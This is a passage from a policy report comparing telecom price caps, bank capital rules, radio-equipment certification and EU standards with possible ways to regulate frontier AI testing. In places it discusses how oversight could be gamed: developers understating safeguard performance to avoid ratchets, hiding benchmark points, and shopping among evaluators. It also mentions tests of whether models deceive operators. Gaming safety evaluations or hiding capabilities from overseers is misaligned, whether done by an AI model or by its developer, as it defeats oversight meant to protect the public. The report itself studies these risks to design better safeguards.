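| 1984–1989 | RPI − 3 |
| 1989–1991 | RPI − 4.5 |
| 1991–1993 | RPI − 6.25 |
| 1993–1997 | RPI − 7.5 |
| 1997–2001 | RPI − 4.5 |
| 2002–2005 | No rise in cash terms |
| January to July 2006 | RPI |

BT met the first target easily. For the 1989 cap, Oftel built a financial model of the company and chose the X it expected to bring BT's return down to its cost of capital by the end of the period (Green 1997, *Has Price Cap Regulation of U.K. Utilities Been a Success?*). Returns stayed high, so Oftel raised X again. The capped prices had fallen by about 27% in real terms by February 1992 (Hansard 1992), and the price of a basket of BT's common services had fallen 40% by July 1996 (Hansard 1996). Cheaper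 equipment and new competitors would have caused some of that fall even without the formula.

A company can also meet a price cap by giving worse service. BT's service deteriorated in 1987, and critics suspected that the cap was the reason. Spiller and Vogelsang, who studied British telephone regulation for the World Bank, doubt it, because BT had not used all the price rises the cap allowed and had been through strikes. But the episode led Oftel to do its own monitoring of service quality and to make BT compensate customers for slow repairs. An AI rule that tightened one measured requirement would need similar checks on anything a developer could neglect in order to meet it.

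As competitors grew, Oftel narrowed the cap. The Independent's *Oftel review cuts BT bills for 16 million* reported in 1996 that the next cap would cover 26% of BT's revenue instead of 64%. Oftel's successor, Ofcom, let the last retail cap expire in July 2006, as it had proposed in *Retail Price Controls* (2006). Some caps on what BT charged other telephone companies continued. According to Ofcom's *Review of BT’s Network Charge Controls*, the cap on the charge for delivering a rival's call to a BT customer went from RPI − 5% to RPI + 3.75% in 2009, which allowed the charge to rise faster than inflation instead of requiring it to fall in real terms. A regulator who assumes steady improvement therefore needs a way to loosen the formula.

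### The American X in court

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted price caps in 1990 for the fees that local telephone companies charged long-distance companies to connect calls. It tried to calculate X from evidence, and courts reviewed its methods. The D.C. Circuit's *Bell Atlantic Telephone Companies v. Federal Communications Commission* (1996) describes the first attempt. One study put the industry's productivity growth at 3.5% a year since 1984, and another put it at 2.1% a year since 1928. The FCC averaged them to get 2.8%, then added half a point because it expected price caps to make companies more efficient, which brought X to 3.3%.

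As a precaution, companies with unusually high profits had to return part of them through lower price limits the next year. The FCC expected this to be rare. By 1993 all seven regional Bell companies had earned enough to have to share profits, a strong sign that X was too low. In 1995 the FCC dropped one doubtful year of data from the first study. This raised that study's estimate from 3.5% to 5% and the minimum X to 4.0%. The court allowed the change because the FCC had explained why it changed its view of the data.

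The FCC was less careful two years later, when it raised X to 6.5%. It now defined X as the amount by which local telephone companies' productivity had grown faster than the whole economy's, plus the amount by which their input prices had risen more slowly. Its estimates for single years ranged from −0.5% in 1986 to 8.8% in 1990, and averages over different periods ending in 1995 ranged from 5.2% to 6.1%. The FCC chose 6.0% and again added half a point. Each tenth of a point was worth $23 million across the industry.

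In *United States Telephone Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (1999), the D.C. Circuit rejected every reason the FCC had given for 6.0%:

- The FCC had called the 1986 figure "improbably low" without showing that anything was wrong with it.
- It had relied on an upward trend from 1992 to 1995, although the figures had risen and fallen before.
- It had given weight to estimates by the telephone company AT&T that differed from its own mainly because of methods it had already rejected.

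The extra half point had also lost its original justification, since data after 1990 should already include the effect of price caps. The court sent the 6.5% figure back for a better explanation, without finding that it was too high. It delayed the effect of its ruling until April 2000, so the connection fees for the year from July 1999 still used 6.5%, as WilmerHale noted. The FCC then kept 6.5% but stopped calling it a measure of productivity. In *Texas Office of Public Utility Counsel v. Federal Communications Commission* (2001), the Fifth Circuit, another appeals court, sent X back again.

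An AI agency would face the same kind of lawsuit, since estimates of ECI growth also depend on the dates chosen. The agency should publish its method before it knows the result, including which years count and how it will treat outliers. Critics would then have a much harder time accusing the agency of choosing a number first and finding reasons afterwards.

### The ratchet problem

A company that improves quickly shows the regulator that it could have met a stricter target. If the regulator then sets one, it punishes the company for its success, and the company will improve more slowly next time. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

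Suppose a company finds a way to save £10 million a year, and the regulator resets prices to match costs every five years. If the company makes the change at the start of a period, it keeps £50 million before the reset. If it makes the change in the final year, it keeps only £10 million, so it would do better to wait until the new cap is in place.

Spiller and Vogelsang say BT's rising X "definitely looks like" a ratchet, though they allow that the regulator may have been learning, or may have deliberately started with a low X. They also point to a political cause, which is that each X was judged against the last, so a regulator who wanted to look successful had to keep raising it until profits fell.

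Regulators can limit the ratchet by leaving a formula alone for a fixed time. Ofcom refused requests for a two-year cap or a mid-term review of one set of charges because either would have weakened the incentive to cut costs. The FCC was less consistent. In 1995 it lowered the price limits of companies that had chosen the 3.3% option to the level they would have reached if X had been 4.0% from the start. In 1997 it backdated its new X by only one year, partly to protect incentives. The D.C. Circuit agreed, reasoning that price caps work only if companies believe their efficiencies "will not come back to haunt them".

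Leaving a generous formula alone is politically hard, as Littlechild found when he became Britain's electricity regulator. The government had given the 12 regional distribution companies five-year caps that let most of them raise prices faster than inflation. Profits soared, and MPs and newspapers demanded that he step in early. He refused, because reopening a cap would have undermined the system he had invented. His planned reset in 1994 cut the companies' revenue by more than a sixth. Then one of them, fighting off a takeover, promised its shareholders a payout worth twice what the government had sold the company for. In March 1995 Littlechild reopened the review, and he later cut prices by about another 10%.

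The ratchet could do more harm in AI, because developers know much more about their safeguards than officials do. If the regulator bases next year's standard on each company's best result this year, a developer that can block 99.9% of attacks would have reason to show only 99% and save the rest for later. The regulator could instead base each company's standard on other companies' results, so that no developer raises its own target much by doing well. Littlechild suggested something similar for water in 1986, with one X for all ten regional authorities, but he now thinks he underestimated how hard it is to fit one number to different companies. With a handful of frontier developers, the comparison would be rough and one company could still move the average.

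A long fixed period is also less attractive in AI. If a telephone regulator sets X too low for five years, customers pay too much, but leaving a weak AI safeguard standard in place that long could do far more harm. An AI regulator will have to tighten sooner, accept some of the ratchet, and reward openness in other ways, such as a faster review for a company that shares a better method.

### How bank capital rises with risk

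Bank regulators index a safety margin rather than a price. A bank's capital is mainly the money its owners have put in and the profits it has kept. Capital absorbs losses from bad loans before depositors do. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes international standards that national authorities turn into law. Its first accord, in 1988, required capital worth at least 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets.

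A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets by multiplying each asset by a weight for its riskiness. Under the first Basel accord, a company loan counted in full, a home mortgage counted for half, and the bonds of most rich countries' governments counted for nothing. A bank with £100 million of each had £150 million of risk-weighted assets and needed 8% of that, or £12 million, in capital. If it sold the bonds and made more company loans with the money, its requirement rose to £20 million because its assets were riskier, and no official had to act.

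The second accord, in 2004, let large banks estimate many of the weights with their own models. A bank that reported less risk needed less capital, and some banks appear to have taken advantage. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a study of German loans by Behn, Haselmann and Vig, found that banks using their own models systematically understated risk, and that those with more to gain understated it more. In 2013 the Basel Committee asked 32 banks to assess the same imaginary loans. Their answers differed enough to move some banks' capital ratios by two percentage points in either direction from a 10% benchmark. However, the committee attributed most of the variation in banks' actual risk weights to real differences in their assets.

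In 2017 the committee responded by requiring that the total a bank uses be at least 72.5% of the total under the standard method. If the standard method gives £100 billion and the bank's own models give £60 billion, the bank must use £72.5 billion. This floor limits what a bank can gain from a model that understates its risk, but still allows a total up to 27.5% below the standard one.

### A buffer that follows the credit cycle

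The third accord, in 2010, added the countercyclical buffer, which makes banks build up extra capital during a lending boom. National authorities begin with the ratio of private debt to the size of the economy, and subtract its long-run trend. The difference is the credit-to-GDP gap. The Basel Committee's guide turns it into a buffer:

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

The buffer is zero when the gap is 2 percentage points or less and stays at 2.5% of risk-weighted assets when the gap is 10 or more. A gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 1.25%. Authorities normally give banks a year's notice of an increase, but can release the buffer immediately in a crisis so that banks can absorb losses without cutting off lending.

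Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements found that the gap is one of the best single warnings of a banking crisis. It can still mislead, mostly because nobody knows the current trend until later data arrive. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) found that revisions to real-time estimates of the US gap were as large as the gap itself. Repullo and Saurina (2011) found that the ratio rises when a recession shrinks the economy faster than debt, so a mechanical rule could demand more capital just as banks can least afford it. The guide therefore leaves the final decision to officials, who must explain it publicly. The Bank of England, for example, has set a buffer of 2% when Britain's gap was well below zero.

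The estimated trend in AI capability is just as sensitive to new data, so a formula that imposed a new duty after every deviation from it would often react to noise.

### Changing the test every year

Stress tests deal with risks that a fixed formula would miss. Each year the US Federal Reserve describes a hypothetical recession and estimates how much each large bank would lose in it. Since 2020, this estimate has helped set the bank's capital requirement. Changing the scenario makes it harder for banks to prepare for one particular disaster, but the scenario can still be too mild. In February 2020 the Federal Reserve published one in which unemployment peaked at 10%. Unemployment reached nearly 15% in April, and the Federal Reserve had to run new scenarios with peaks of up to 19.5%.

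The Federal Reserve long kept the details of its stress-test models secret so that banks could not tailor their business to them. Banking groups sued in 2024, arguing that the secrecy made their capital requirements unpredictable, and in 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models. An AI regulator could avoid some of this conflict by publishing the type of emergency it will test each year, such as the theft of a model's weights, while keeping the test questions secret.

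The formulas adjust automatically, but people have been slow to repair them. The main Basel agreements came in 1988, 2004, 2010 and 2017, and countries took years more to put each into law. At 14 ECI points a year, AI would advance 84 points in six years, the shortest gap between those agreements. An AI regulator that borrowed the formulas would have to revise them much faster.

### Mehta's buffers for AI

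*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to adapt the Basel system to AI. The July proposal covers models that companies use internally and would begin as a voluntary pilot. Its buffer consists, instead of capital, of more testing, independent audits, tighter network isolation and limits on how quickly a company may expand a model's use. Three measurements determine the buffer's size.

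Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do. It multiplies the model's effective training compute by its autonomy and its reach, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the time experts have spent attacking the model, giving less weight to hours from testers who depend on the company or have poor access to the model. The Alignment Robustness Score, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions.

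In an appendix, Mehta considers an imaginary research agent trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Multiplying that figure by the agent's autonomy (0.70) and reach (0.15) gives 3.15 × 10^25. But the company has disclosed little about the agent's tools, so autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25. The rule uses these upper values, which raise the result to about 6.4 × 10^25. The company's limited disclosure therefore puts the model above the 5 × 10^25 threshold for the strictest tier. Using the upper values when disclosure is limited is clever, and a regulator could do the same in other rules.

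The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours of attack testing:

| Testers | Hours worked | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The model also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the minimum of 0.75. The company must therefore isolate it more strictly, suspend its ability to write to production software until an independent audit, stop expanding its use, and pay for an independent evaluation.

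Mehta says that the access weights are placeholders and that a pilot would have to calibrate all the thresholds. The weights matter a great deal, because if the weight for the company's own team were 0.65 instead of 0.3, the same testing would count as 1,008 hours and pass. Even with the original weights, the company could reach 1,000 by having its own staff work about 1,370 more hours, with no extra hours from outsiders. Mehta would discount repeated tests, which should help, but a separate minimum for independent hours would be simpler and harder to evade.

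The relative scales are a more serious weakness. If every developer's models become twice as autonomous in a year, the most autonomous one still scores 1 and the agent in the example still scores 0.70. The measured risk doesn't change, although the whole industry has become more dangerous, so the rule would miss the kind of build-up across companies that it is meant to detect. Scoring autonomy against fixed descriptions of each level would avoid this problem.

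### The surge index

Mehta's counterpart to the credit gap is a Capability Surge Index. It tracks how fast total Compute-at-Risk is growing at the most important laboratories, scores on standard agent tests, and any crossings of danger thresholds agreed in advance. When the index rises, requirements would tighten across the industry. A coordinator would decide by how much and explain why, as bank authorities do. But Mehta gives no formula for converting the index into a requirement, like the one that converts a credit gap into a buffer.

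The index would cover a period of weeks to a few quarters. A window of a few weeks would often contain no new ECI record, so a single release could look like a surge. A window of two or three quarters would be steadier but slower to respond. Mehta partly deals with this by letting a dangerous test result tighten the rules immediately.

The index would also relax requirements when progress slows. Mehta argues that rules which visibly loosen in calm periods are more likely to survive politically. That may be true, but the proposal takes the comparison with banking too far. Authorities release a bank's buffer so that its capital can absorb losses, but when AI progress pauses, existing models can do just as much harm as before. Requirements aimed at the speed of progress, such as a compulsory wait between releases, could reasonably loosen, but those aimed at what a model can do should not.

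### A simple rule and how it fails

A regulator could try something much simpler first. Suppose each new frontier model needs a minimum number of hours of independent expert testing, and the number rises with its ECI score:

hours = 1,000 + 100 × (ECI − 160)

Claude Fable 5.2, at 174, would need 2,400 hours, or ten weeks for six specialists working 40 hours a week. At 14 points a year, the requirement would grow by 1,400 hours annually. The table shows what the rule would demand two years later in four situations:

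| Situation | True ECI | Measured ECI | Hours the rule demands | Hours at the true ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth stays at 14 points a year | 202 | 202 | 5,200 | 5,200 |
| Growth doubles | 230 | 230 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| The company hides 7 points | 202 | 195 | 4,500 | 5,200 |
| The benchmarks stop at 180 | 202 | 180 | 3,000 | 5,200 |

The rule works well with faster growth, as long as capability is measured honestly and enough testers are available. Hiding seven points would save a company about three weeks of testing, which could tempt it when a rival is about to release a model. But companies also like to advertise high scores, so the regulator should use the best score anyone has obtained with the model, including any the company advertises. It should also freeze one version of the index for each year, because at 100 hours a point, a change in statistical method could add or remove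 days of testing.

Saturation is a bigger problem, because once models answer nearly every question correctly, the index can't measure the difference between 188 and 202, and the requirement stops rising while the models keep improving. The regulator could then add a fixed 1,400 hours a year until harder tests are ready. Like X in a price cap, that figure relies on a forecast. In the first year, the rule would demand 600 unnecessary hours if growth had slowed to 8 points a year, and 1,400 too few if growth had doubled.

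A steeper formula could become impossible to meet. If the hours doubled with every 14 points, the 2,400 needed today would become 76,800 in five years, or about 38 people working full-time for a year on one model. Oftel planned for a similar problem when it froze BT's cash prices in 2002. High inflation would have made the freeze very harsh, so if inflation passed 4%, the limit would become RPI − 4%. An AI formula should also have a ceiling, but reaching it should lead to a review, not simply excuse the developer from further testing.

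Testers can also fill hours with poor work. Hours are an even less reliable measure when AI agents do the testing, since 650 agents could record 5,200 hours overnight. The rule should therefore count human hours separately and require evaluators to plant known weaknesses and report how many the testers find.

### Why price and capital are easier to index

Safety has no unit of measurement, unlike prices, which anyone can read from a bill, or bank capital, which accountants can check against a bank's books. Mehta acknowledges this and adds that nobody trades on a laboratory's riskiness, whereas investors constantly reprice banks.

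Capital also covers losses from causes that nobody predicted. A pound of capital absorbs a pound of losses, whether they come from mortgages, fraud or a pandemic. But an hour spent testing whether a model can help with biological weapons offers almost no protection against an attack on a power grid. Doubling the testing hours may therefore add much less safety than doubling a bank's capital.

Mistakes in a price cap also show up quickly. When X was too low, BT's profits rose, and the regulator could see this in the annual accounts. A testing requirement that is too low may produce no visible sign until something goes badly wrong. A telephone company also earns more by beating its target, while a developer gains nothing from testing beyond the minimum unless the regulator adds a reward. Even for prices, Beesley and Littlechild (1989) concluded in *The Regulation of Privatized Monopolies in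 the United Kingdom* that regulation was likely to work better where technology changed slowly.

Littlechild could correct a cap that was too generous by cutting prices in one step, and central banks can lend to a bank whose buffer has run out, but no comparable remedy exists once thieves have copied a model. Mehta takes seriously the objection that ratios and tiers could make a guess look like a measurement, and answers that a pilot should test the metrics before anyone relies on them.

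A regulator can still use formulas for countable resources. The budget for outside evaluators, the minimum hours of independent testing and the number of attack attempts in a release test could all rise each year by default. The regulator should not use these formulas to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, because a model can undergo all the required testing and still fail.

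## Technical standards and outside certifiers

A rule that requires 2,400 hours of independent testing does not specify what the testers should do or who counts as a competent tester. Legislators seldom settle these details themselves. In many industries, they set the aim in law, a technical body writes the detailed requirements and test methods, and private laboratories check products against them. The United States has used this system for radio equipment for 25 years.

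### How the United States approves radio equipment

The FCC limits the radio signals that phones, routers and other devices may emit, mainly to keep the devices from interfering with one another. A manufacturer sends its device to a laboratory, which measures the signals and writes a report. A private certification body reviews the report and decides whether to grant the certificate the manufacturer needs to sell the device. Accreditation bodies assess the laboratories and certifiers at least every two years, according to the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026).

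Manufacturers once had to get these certificates from the FCC itself. *Streamlining the Equipment Authorization Procedure* (2000) reports that the FCC designated the first 13 private certifiers that June, hoping to speed up approvals and free its staff for enforcement. Manufacturers could still apply to the FCC, but by the time of the FCC's *Authorization of Radiofrequency Equipment* (2015), private bodies were handling more than 98% of certifications, and the FCC stopped accepting applications.

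| Date | Recognised certifiers | Scale of the system |
|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | 13 | Manufacturers choose between a certifier and the FCC |
| December 2014 | 36 | Certifiers handle over 98% of certifications |
| August 2018 | 39 | 546 recognised laboratories |
| 2025 | 39 | 43,131 certificates in the year |

The 2018 figures come from Hurst's *Case Study* (2018), and the 2025 total comes from IB-Lenhardt's *KL-Certification Ranks First in FCC TCB Data for 2025* (2026). Hurst, an FCC official, called the approvals "very fast" but did not say how long they took.

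The FCC still reviews new technology. It publishes a list of equipment whose test methods are not yet mature, and a certifier must get guidance from FCC engineers before approving anything on it. The engineers processed 1,202 such items in 2025, about 3% of the number of certificates, and the wait could be several months. If each review took three months, about 300 would be open at once. If the engineers reviewed all 43,131 devices at that speed, nearly 10,800 would be open.

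An AI agency could copy this list by examining new kinds of danger itself and handing the routine work to outside certifiers once a test was reliable.

### Checking the certifiers

Certifiers must retest a sample of the products they have approved, and the FCC's guidance has long set the minimum at 5%. If a certifier wrongly approves ten devices, a 5% random sample has a 40% chance of including at least one of them. With 100 wrong approvals, the chance is over 99%. Sampling is therefore good at exposing a certifier that makes many mistakes, but it would usually miss a single dangerous product, which is the bigger worry in AI.

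Certifiers also retest only their own approvals, so they have little reason to look hard for mistakes. The FCC chose this arrangement partly to stop certifiers from casting doubt on their rivals' work. An AI agency should have someone else do the retesting, but it could copy the FCC's range of penalties. The FCC can make a careless certifier seek guidance on every application for at least 30 days, limit what the certifier may approve, or withdraw its recognition.

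Broadcasters and radio amateurs did not want the FCC to delegate all device approvals to private certifiers. ARRL, the amateurs' association, claimed that certifiers had wrongly approved many devices. The FCC replied that ARRL had named only one. It also said that the vast majority of retested devices complied, and that most failures it investigated had arisen after approval, for instance when a manufacturer changed its production process. This is reasonable evidence that private certification works for radio, though much of it comes from certifiers checking their own work.

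### The 2025 rules on untrustworthy laboratories

Accreditors checked whether a laboratory was competent, but not whether its owner might threaten national security. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (May 2025) barred laboratories, certifiers and accreditors in which a prohibited entity holds 10% or more. All three groups must also report any owner with 5% or more. The prohibited entities include foreign adversary governments and companies on several federal security lists. By April 2026, 23 laboratories had lost or failed to obtain recognition under these rules.

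By 2024, most testing had moved abroad. Laboratories in the United States tested only 3.6% of newly certified devices that year, and those in countries with mutual recognition agreements tested another 12.5%. The FCC now plans a faster queue for new technology tested in the United States or in countries with suitable trade agreements.

The FCC worries that laboratories could leak the confidential designs they see before a product goes on sale. Its example, Chinese phones that quickly imitated the iPhone X, doesn't show that any laboratory did so. But AI evaluators may handle unreleased models with their safeguards removed, and the theft of one such model could do far more damage than a copied phone. An AI agency should check evaluators' ownership and security before it recognises them, not 25 years later as the FCC did.

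### Telephone equipment and the industry council

The FCC went further with equipment that plugs into the wired telephone network. In 2000 it handed responsibility for the technical criteria to an industry council, the Administrative Council for Terminal Attachments. The FCC kept a short list of harms that the criteria must prevent, such as electric shocks to telephone workers and damage to the network. Accredited standards organisations draft the criteria, and the council gives the public 30 days to object before it publishes them. Objectors can appeal to the FCC.

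This arrangement also avoids a legal problem. When a US agency writes a private standard into a federal regulation, it can adopt only a particular edition. That edition stays in force until the agency changes its rule, even if the standards body issues a better one. The FCC faces this problem with radio equipment, and in 2015 it gave its engineering office more freedom to deal with minor technical issues when standards change. For telephones, the FCC left the criteria out of its regulations, so the council can replace them directly.

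The council had favourable conditions because wired telephones were a mature technology and its members had opposing interests. Telephone companies wanted to protect their networks, while manufacturers wanted to sell equipment without expensive tests. A council of AI developers would lack that balance, because weak criteria would save all of them money.

### Numbered releases in mobile standards

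Mobile phone standards change much faster. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), an alliance of regional standards organisations founded in 1998, publishes its specifications in numbered releases. Engineers from network operators and manufacturers first agree on what a service should do, then design the system, and finally specify the exact messages that devices will exchange. 3GPP freezes each release on a planned date, after which members can correct errors but can't add features. Late proposals go into the next release instead of delaying the current one.

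3GPP finished Release 15, the first for 5G, in mid-2018, and the next three followed at intervals of about two years. Each release gives manufacturers a fixed target for a set of products while engineers work on the next release. Old phones keep working because a phone signals which features it supports, and the network uses only those. But new generations use new radio signals, so operators run the old and new networks side by side for years.

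Companies cooperate on phone standards because a phone that can't connect to a network is worthless, and its buyer finds out within minutes. They also earn royalties when their patents become part of a standard, so they have reason to send good engineers to standards bodies. AI safety standards don't create the same incentive, because a model works just as well for most customers whether or not its developer follows them.

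Radio interference is a closer comparison. A badly made transmitter may work perfectly for its owner while disrupting the neighbours' equipment, so the law has to require approval.

Industries sometimes write safety standards without being forced to. Fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s because they were paying for electrical fires. American nuclear operators set up a joint inspection institute in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident threatened them all. AI developers began drafting their common scale for jailbreaks after the government forced Fable 5 off the market. In each case, the companies acted after a loss or a scare, which would be too late for the worst AI risks.

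A regulator could still copy the release system. It could freeze a set of safety tests each year, allow urgent corrections when someone finds a new jailbreak, and start work on the next set immediately. A two-year cycle would be too long, because the frontier would advance 28 ECI points in that time at Epoch AI's September rate. Each release should keep some of the previous year's tests so that evaluators can compare models tested under different releases.

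### Europe's late standards

Under the EU's AI Act, authorities presume that a company following an official "harmonised standard" meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Companies can comply in other ways, but they must then show that their approach meets the requirements.

In May 2023, the European Commission asked Europe's two main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI systems. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes the delays to the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee, and to the request for standards in areas that had no established methods.

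CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up standards development in October 2025, as they describe in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If a draft passed its public enquiry, they would skip the final vote and hold remaining comments for the next version. Even so, the draft of *AI Risk Management* (2026) did not reach public enquiry until May 2026.

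In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard, which covers quality management. The standard took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 41 months after the Commission's request. It sets out how a company should organise and document its work. These procedures are useful, but they are much easier to standardise than a measurement of whether an AI system is safe.

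The delay pushed back the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, the Commission first proposed that the rules start once the standards and guidance were ready, and no later than a set date. Legislators instead chose fixed dates, which the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products. Legislators adopted the final text on 29 June, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, less than five weeks before the original date.

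Fixed dates are better, because the Commission's plan would have given companies on the standards committee a reason to work slowly. The standards could still be late again, but the Act already lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when the standards bodies fail to deliver. A legislature that relies on a committee should set a date on which such a substitute takes over automatically.

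Transparency is a concern as well as speed. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how these bodies work. Public access matters more when the committee skips a vote, because outsiders then have one fewer chance to object.

### The Code of Practice

The delayed standards cover uses such as screening job applicants. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It relies instead on the voluntary Code of Practice, which doesn't give companies the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

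A code can be much quicker to write. Independent experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in about ten months, with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. The EU's AI Office will review it at least every two years, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. If each revision took another ten months, the evidence behind the Code could be almost 40 ECI points out of date before a new version replaced it.

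Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security* notes that companies must reassess their own safety frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate. These reassessments keep the Code's general duties useful for longer, but they leave the details to the companies.

The AI Office can now question those choices. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. The answers could show the Office which parts of the Code need revising before the two years are up.

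### The American centre and its missing methods

In the United States, CAISI is the natural body to develop frontier AI standards. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which also designates American radio certifiers for the FCC. Mehta notes that the government redirected CAISI towards standards and innovation in 2025, and that the center concentrates on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. It cannot enforce its findings or require incident reports.

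In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a much larger role for CAISI, which would test the most capable models before release, develop standards for outside assessors and certify those assessors. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but not block it, and a developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that the testing requirement would therefore have least effect when CAISI was busiest, and suggested a limited extension of the deadline instead of automatic permission to release.

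Its more basic objection was that the plan relied on methods nobody had built. There was no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's contribution to its own development. METR later made a serious attempt to measure that contribution in its assessment of Anthropic, but its estimate of the speed-up varied too much with the assumptions to support a legal threshold. Delegating the definitions to an agency doesn't guarantee that they will be settled quickly. The institute noted that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, officials had still not decided which incidents companies must report.

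The institute also warned that whoever writes the tests largely decides what a law that looks neutral requires. Developers have most of the expertise, so CAISI will need their help. The institute would accept that help if CAISI published its methods, had outsiders validate them and kept the final say.

The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) addresses the work of third-party evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the EU and Britain. Shared methods could save developers money by sparing them from repeating the same test in every country.

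### When developers choose their evaluators

When the FCC proposed handing all certification to private bodies, Cisco and HP worried that certifiers might charge extra for quick service. The FCC answered that manufacturers could choose among 36 certifiers based on cost or other factors. Such competition does limited harm when the test measures a radio signal, because another laboratory can repeat the measurement, but it is more dangerous when evaluators have to use judgement.

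Evaluators don't have to be corrupt for this to go wrong. Suppose each one has a 20% chance of mistakenly passing an unsafe model, and their mistakes are independent. A developer consults several in private and publishes only the best result:

| Evaluators consulted | Chance that at least one passes the model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

Developers should have to register each evaluation before it starts and report the result to the regulator, even if they abandon the evaluation halfway.

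Anthropic calls the problem "evaluator shopping". Its June framework suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria set in advance, such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases. An industry fund could pay the evaluators, who might have to wait before taking a job with a developer.

A field experiment in India suggests that auditors report more accurately when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them and someone rechecks their work. Factories in Gujarat had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to assign auditors at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors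 were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. But the researchers could recheck pollution with an instrument, whereas a regulator often has no known right answer to compare with a judgement about AI risk.

If ratings are based on public reasoning, an evaluator could also do excellent work and still look careless because the developer redacted its best evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's. The officials who set the ratings therefore need to read the full report. Random assignment also has little effect when only two or three evaluators are qualified, and Anthropic says that a mature group of such evaluators doesn't yet exist.

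The Institute for Security and Technology questions whether private evaluators are needed. Governments usually rely on them when there are too many products for officials to check, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers could start sooner, would not depend on the developers for income, and could use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. This argument is persuasive for the most dangerous tests. But a government can also favour a company or hide an embarrassing result, so an outside evaluator should examine the same model and be free to publish any disagreement.

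### Licensed private regulators

In 2023, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets", which would delegate more than testing. Governments would set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would audit the regulators and could revoke the licence of any that failed to achieve the outcomes. The independent verification organisations in the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts are a step in this direction.

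Private regulators could shorten regulatory lag considerably. They could change their methods in a week and pay experts more than a government can. Several regulators trying different methods would also learn more than one agency with a single rulebook.

A regulator's performance is hard to measure when the harms it is meant to prevent are rare. A government could require that customers lose less than a certain amount to fraud committed with a model, and it would soon see which regulator was doing badly. But if an acceptable regulator allows one catastrophe in 1,000 years and a terrible one allows one in 50, the terrible one still has about an 82% chance of a clean record after ten years. Meanwhile, developers would move towards the least demanding regulator. Regulatory markets are therefore worth trying for common, measurable harms, while a public authority remains responsible for preventing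 rare disasters.

### When to hand over a test

Delegation speeds up revision if the technical body can finish its work. At 14 ECI points a year, AI improves by 48 points while a standard that takes 41 months is being developed, but by only about one point during the telephone council's 30-day notice period. The council started with established test methods, though, while the European committee had to invent many of its own.

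Before an AI agency delegates a test to outside certifiers, it could have two independent teams run the test on the same model and on several versions containing hidden weaknesses. If both teams find most of the weaknesses and reach similar conclusions, certifiers can take over the test. Checks for known hacking techniques might soon meet this standard. Tests for whether a model would deceive its operators probably won't, so the agency should keep them in its own laboratory. It will need that laboratory anyway, because officials who no longer run tests will find it hard to tell when a certifier has run one badly.

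## Review boards: membership, powers and staff

Even when a laboratory is well run, other people still have to make some judgements. Suppose a safeguard passes its release test with two failures in 6,300 attacks, both from the same new technique. An official who checks only the number would allow the release without first asking, as an expert would, how quickly that technique might spread.

A standing review board brings such experts together. Legislators who create one must decide whether its decisions are binding, whether it sits inside the company, who appoints its members, what they can see and what they publish. Existing bodies differ on all of these points:

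| Body | Who chooses it | Power | Access | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA advisory committee | The FDA | Advice | Trial data and the FDA's analysis | Open meetings and votes |
| US hospital ethics committee | The hospital | Can refuse a study | The research plan | Usually very little |
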